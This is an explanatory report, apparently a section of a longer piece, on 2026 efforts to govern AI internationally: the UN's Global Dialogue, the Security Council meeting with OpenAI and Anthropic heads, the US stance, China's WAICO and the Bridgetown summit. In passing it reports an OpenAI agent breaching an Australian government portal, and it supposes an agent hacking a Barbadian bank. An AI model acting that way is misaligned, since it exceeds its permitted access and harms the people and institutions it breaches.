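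The UN has little money to cover such a gap. Daily Tribune's *Four figures vying to lead embattled UN* (2026) describes an organization facing "financial Armageddon" because the United States refuses to pay its bills. A state can pay late for a long time, since it loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes two full years of dues. Any new body funded from the regular budget would compete with programmes that the UN already struggles to fund.

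Medicines regulators charge companies for reviewing their products, and an AI agency could do the same. This would make it less dependent on governments. But a company's home government would have to allow the charge, and an agency that relied on fees from a few companies might hesitate to offend them.

### From a promise to a two-day meeting

Governments promised an AI panel and a Global Dialogue in September 2024, in an agreement on digital technology called the Global Digital Compact. They took 11 months to agree on the resolution that created both bodies, and the Dialogue first met 11 months later, on 6 and 7 July 2026. The process from promise to first meeting took 22 months, even though governments used the easiest legal route.

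The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, though not every government supported its aims. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). An American official still spoke at the Dialogue in Geneva. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasized AI adoption, economic growth and individual liberty, while the European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

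The Dialogue may be short-lived, because the Assembly has provided for only one more session, in May 2027. People at a July discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that the scientific panel has a longer mandate. If the Assembly did not renew the Dialogue, the panel could still report, but governments would lose the forum meant for discussing its findings.

Senior UN officials expect little more from all 193 members. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that getting them to agree was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), thought binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

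The ITU is already a specialized agency, so it can work on AI without a new treaty. It mainly writes technical standards. In March 2025 it adopted one for measuring the abilities of general-purpose AI models. A shared way of measuring models would let regulators in different countries compare their results. In July 2026 the ITU started groups on AI in robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents. One of its officials called standards the most practical place to begin cooperation.

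ITU standards are voluntary unless a government or a customer insists on them, but whoever writes them has some control over what counts as safe. Stokel-Walker reports that Chinese companies and institutions are prominent in this work, and that a Western specialist who chairs an ITU group complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

The ITU also helped to set up the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members are meant to help spread AI to poorer countries. They include more than 40 heads of government, UN officials and company executives, but nobody from the US or Chinese government. Campaigners have criticized the commission for leaving out charities and academics. It is modelled on a broadband commission set up in 2010, and 15 years later about a quarter of the world's people were still offline.

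### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both asked governments for common rules. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News (2026) report these positions:

| Speaker | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | International standards; fast, accurate incident reports; secure channels for sharing them |
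| Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; common tests; better ways to verify what models can do; incident reports |
| Ed Miliband, Britain | One set of global standards, with AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Jean-Noël Barrot, France | International regulation, as with nuclear technology |
| Fu Cong, China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation; open models; free choice of technology for every country |
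| Kratsios, United States | National expertise and shared good practice; no new global governance structure |

ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) includes Altman's list and reports that both companies released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. That timing is a fair reason to doubt how much the companies would give up voluntarily.

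Governments could do most of what the two men asked without a new agency. National regulators can agree on tests, and officials can exchange incident reports over a secure line. Amodei's request for verification is harder to meet, because the company and its government would have to let an outsider check.

Britain's plan to use the G20, a group of large economies, avoids some of the UN's problems. Only about 20 members, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, would have to agree, instead of 193. But the G20 also works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot bind its members. Most poorer countries have no seat there, so others would write the standards without them.

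### The American case

Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control over AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure. He wanted each government to build its own expertise and institutions, and governments to cooperate mainly by sharing what had worked. American allies would share in the technology's benefits.

The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the country was far ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there, and that he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

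This case rests partly on national interest, since a common limit would restrict the leading country most. But it also includes an argument that other countries could accept, which is that a national regulator answers to its own voters and can change a bad rule without asking 192 other governments. The UN also needed 22 months to arrange one meeting, which suggests that a global body would struggle to keep up with new technology.

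National expertise helps less when harm crosses a border, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal. Many small countries would also need years and outside money to develop the expertise Kratsios recommends.

The United States does cooperate with other countries on AI, and two days after the meeting it announced a channel with China for incidents. It also leads Pax Silica, a coalition launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including the European Union and Germany. The coalition's founding declaration is not binding, so signatories can join quickly and can easily ignore its terms.

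Participants in the July discussion questioned what Pax Silica could offer, since it had no public plan. Many members also wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. A country that relies on American AI instead of a global agreement depends on US government decisions it cannot influence.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

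China has used the treaty route, but outside the UN. Its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the ceremony.

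Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to American export controls. He criticized limits on selling advanced chips and said that countries should cooperate on AI instead of one country working alone (La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026)). At the Security Council, Fu similarly warned against forming cliques and forcing other countries to take sides.

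Anna Sytnik (2026) describes the agreement's terms in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Any state may join, and each member has one vote in a council that tries to decide by consensus but can otherwise decide by two-thirds of the votes. The organization covers only civilian AI and is meant to help coordinate standards, train specialists and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it.

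Membership had grown to 38 by August. If all 38 voted, 26 could adopt a decision over China's objection, so China has less formal control than a permanent member has in the Security Council. But it has other advantages in practice, because the headquarters are in Shanghai and most members will need Chinese technology more than China needs theirs. Sytnik notes that the agreement doesn't limit how much one donor may give, require a public register of donations or establish an independent scientific panel. A large donor could therefore gain influence without winning a vote.

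WAICO's only permanent organs are a council and a secretariat. It has no inspectorate and leaves disputes to consultation between the states involved, so it would do little about a dangerous training run in China or the United States. Its appeal lies more in practical benefits, and Sytnik lists Chinese promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries, centres for applying AI and a weather warning system for 30 countries. The UN can include countries in meetings, but it has no chips or models to give them.

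Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also said few African countries had taken part, which fits poorly with the 10 that signed on the first day. Five more countries, including Togo and Sudan, took part in a signing on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

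But no member of the G7 or the European Union has signed, and China's partners are divided. Seven of the 11 members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, are founders, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not join. India wants to speak for developing countries itself.

Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that it may expel countries from its coalition if they also join the Chinese system. If Washington followed through, smaller states would have to choose between suppliers, and safety rules covering both groups would be harder to write.

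China ratified the agreement first, in early November, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), and Russia accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement took effect on 26 November. The article gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two.

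### Poorer states and the Bridgetown summit

The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months to prepare for the Geneva Dialogue. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which means developing the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and regulate AI. Most other groups ranked safety first. The ranking covers governments of all kinds, so it does not show what poorer states want, but those states have the most to gain from capacity-building.

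Participants at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of AI chips so that each country would have at least a basic amount of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing statement asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Guterres has proposed a global fund for this purpose.

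Some of this help would improve safety too. The UN's AI panel reported in a brief published the day before the summit that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If they had computers and training, local testers could notice a safeguard failing in Barbadian Creole that a company in California would probably miss.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. UN News's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that she would make both terms a condition of buying AI. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, has little power to set such terms alone. A group of Caribbean or African states could have more if they agreed on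 one contract and refused to buy without it, and they would not need a UN treaty to do so.

At the summit, Guterres asked all UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that could not otherwise comply. The earlier cases suggest a year is enough for a resolution but not a treaty. The Assembly could adopt principles over American objections, but independent evaluation of American models would still depend on cooperation from the companies or their government.

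The request links the support poorer states want to the safety rules that most other groups put first, which counts in its favour. The support needs funding, though, and governments have often delivered less climate money than they promised. China can meanwhile offer training places and open models without asking anyone to accept outside evaluation.

### The missing Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the framework. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a candidate. By early December the Council had held ten informal ballots without agreeing on a candidate, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general*.

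Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads UNCTAD, led with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of those against came from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 in favour and 5 against, with only one permanent member opposed. Rafael Grossi of Argentina, who heads the IAEA, had 7 in favour and 8 against, including three permanent members.

Legit.ng's *UN secretary-general race* reports what several candidates said about AI at a public debate in July. Grynspan wanted AI to spread faster so that the gap between rich and poor countries would not widen. Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana spoke about young people's worries over jobs and creativity. Nusseibeh had not yet entered the race.

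Grossi doubted that the world could have an "IAEA for AI", because so many people develop models. He preferred a platform where governments would work out rules of behaviour together. He knows better than most people what such an inspectorate requires, but his objection applies much less to the largest training runs.

A Secretary-General cannot create an agency or force a state to join one. But he or she proposes the UN's budget, can call governments together and, under the 2025 resolution, recommends the members of the AI panel. A candidate for the post who campaigned for a strong AI agency would risk an American veto. The US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, has said the next Secretary-General must align with "American values and interests".

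The Council could still choose a secretary-general at the last minute, as it did in 1971, when it chose Kurt Waldheim ten days before his term began. If it does not, some diplomats expect a senior UN official to act as caretaker while the Council looks for new candidates. Guterres's deadline for the AI framework would still fall in November 2027.
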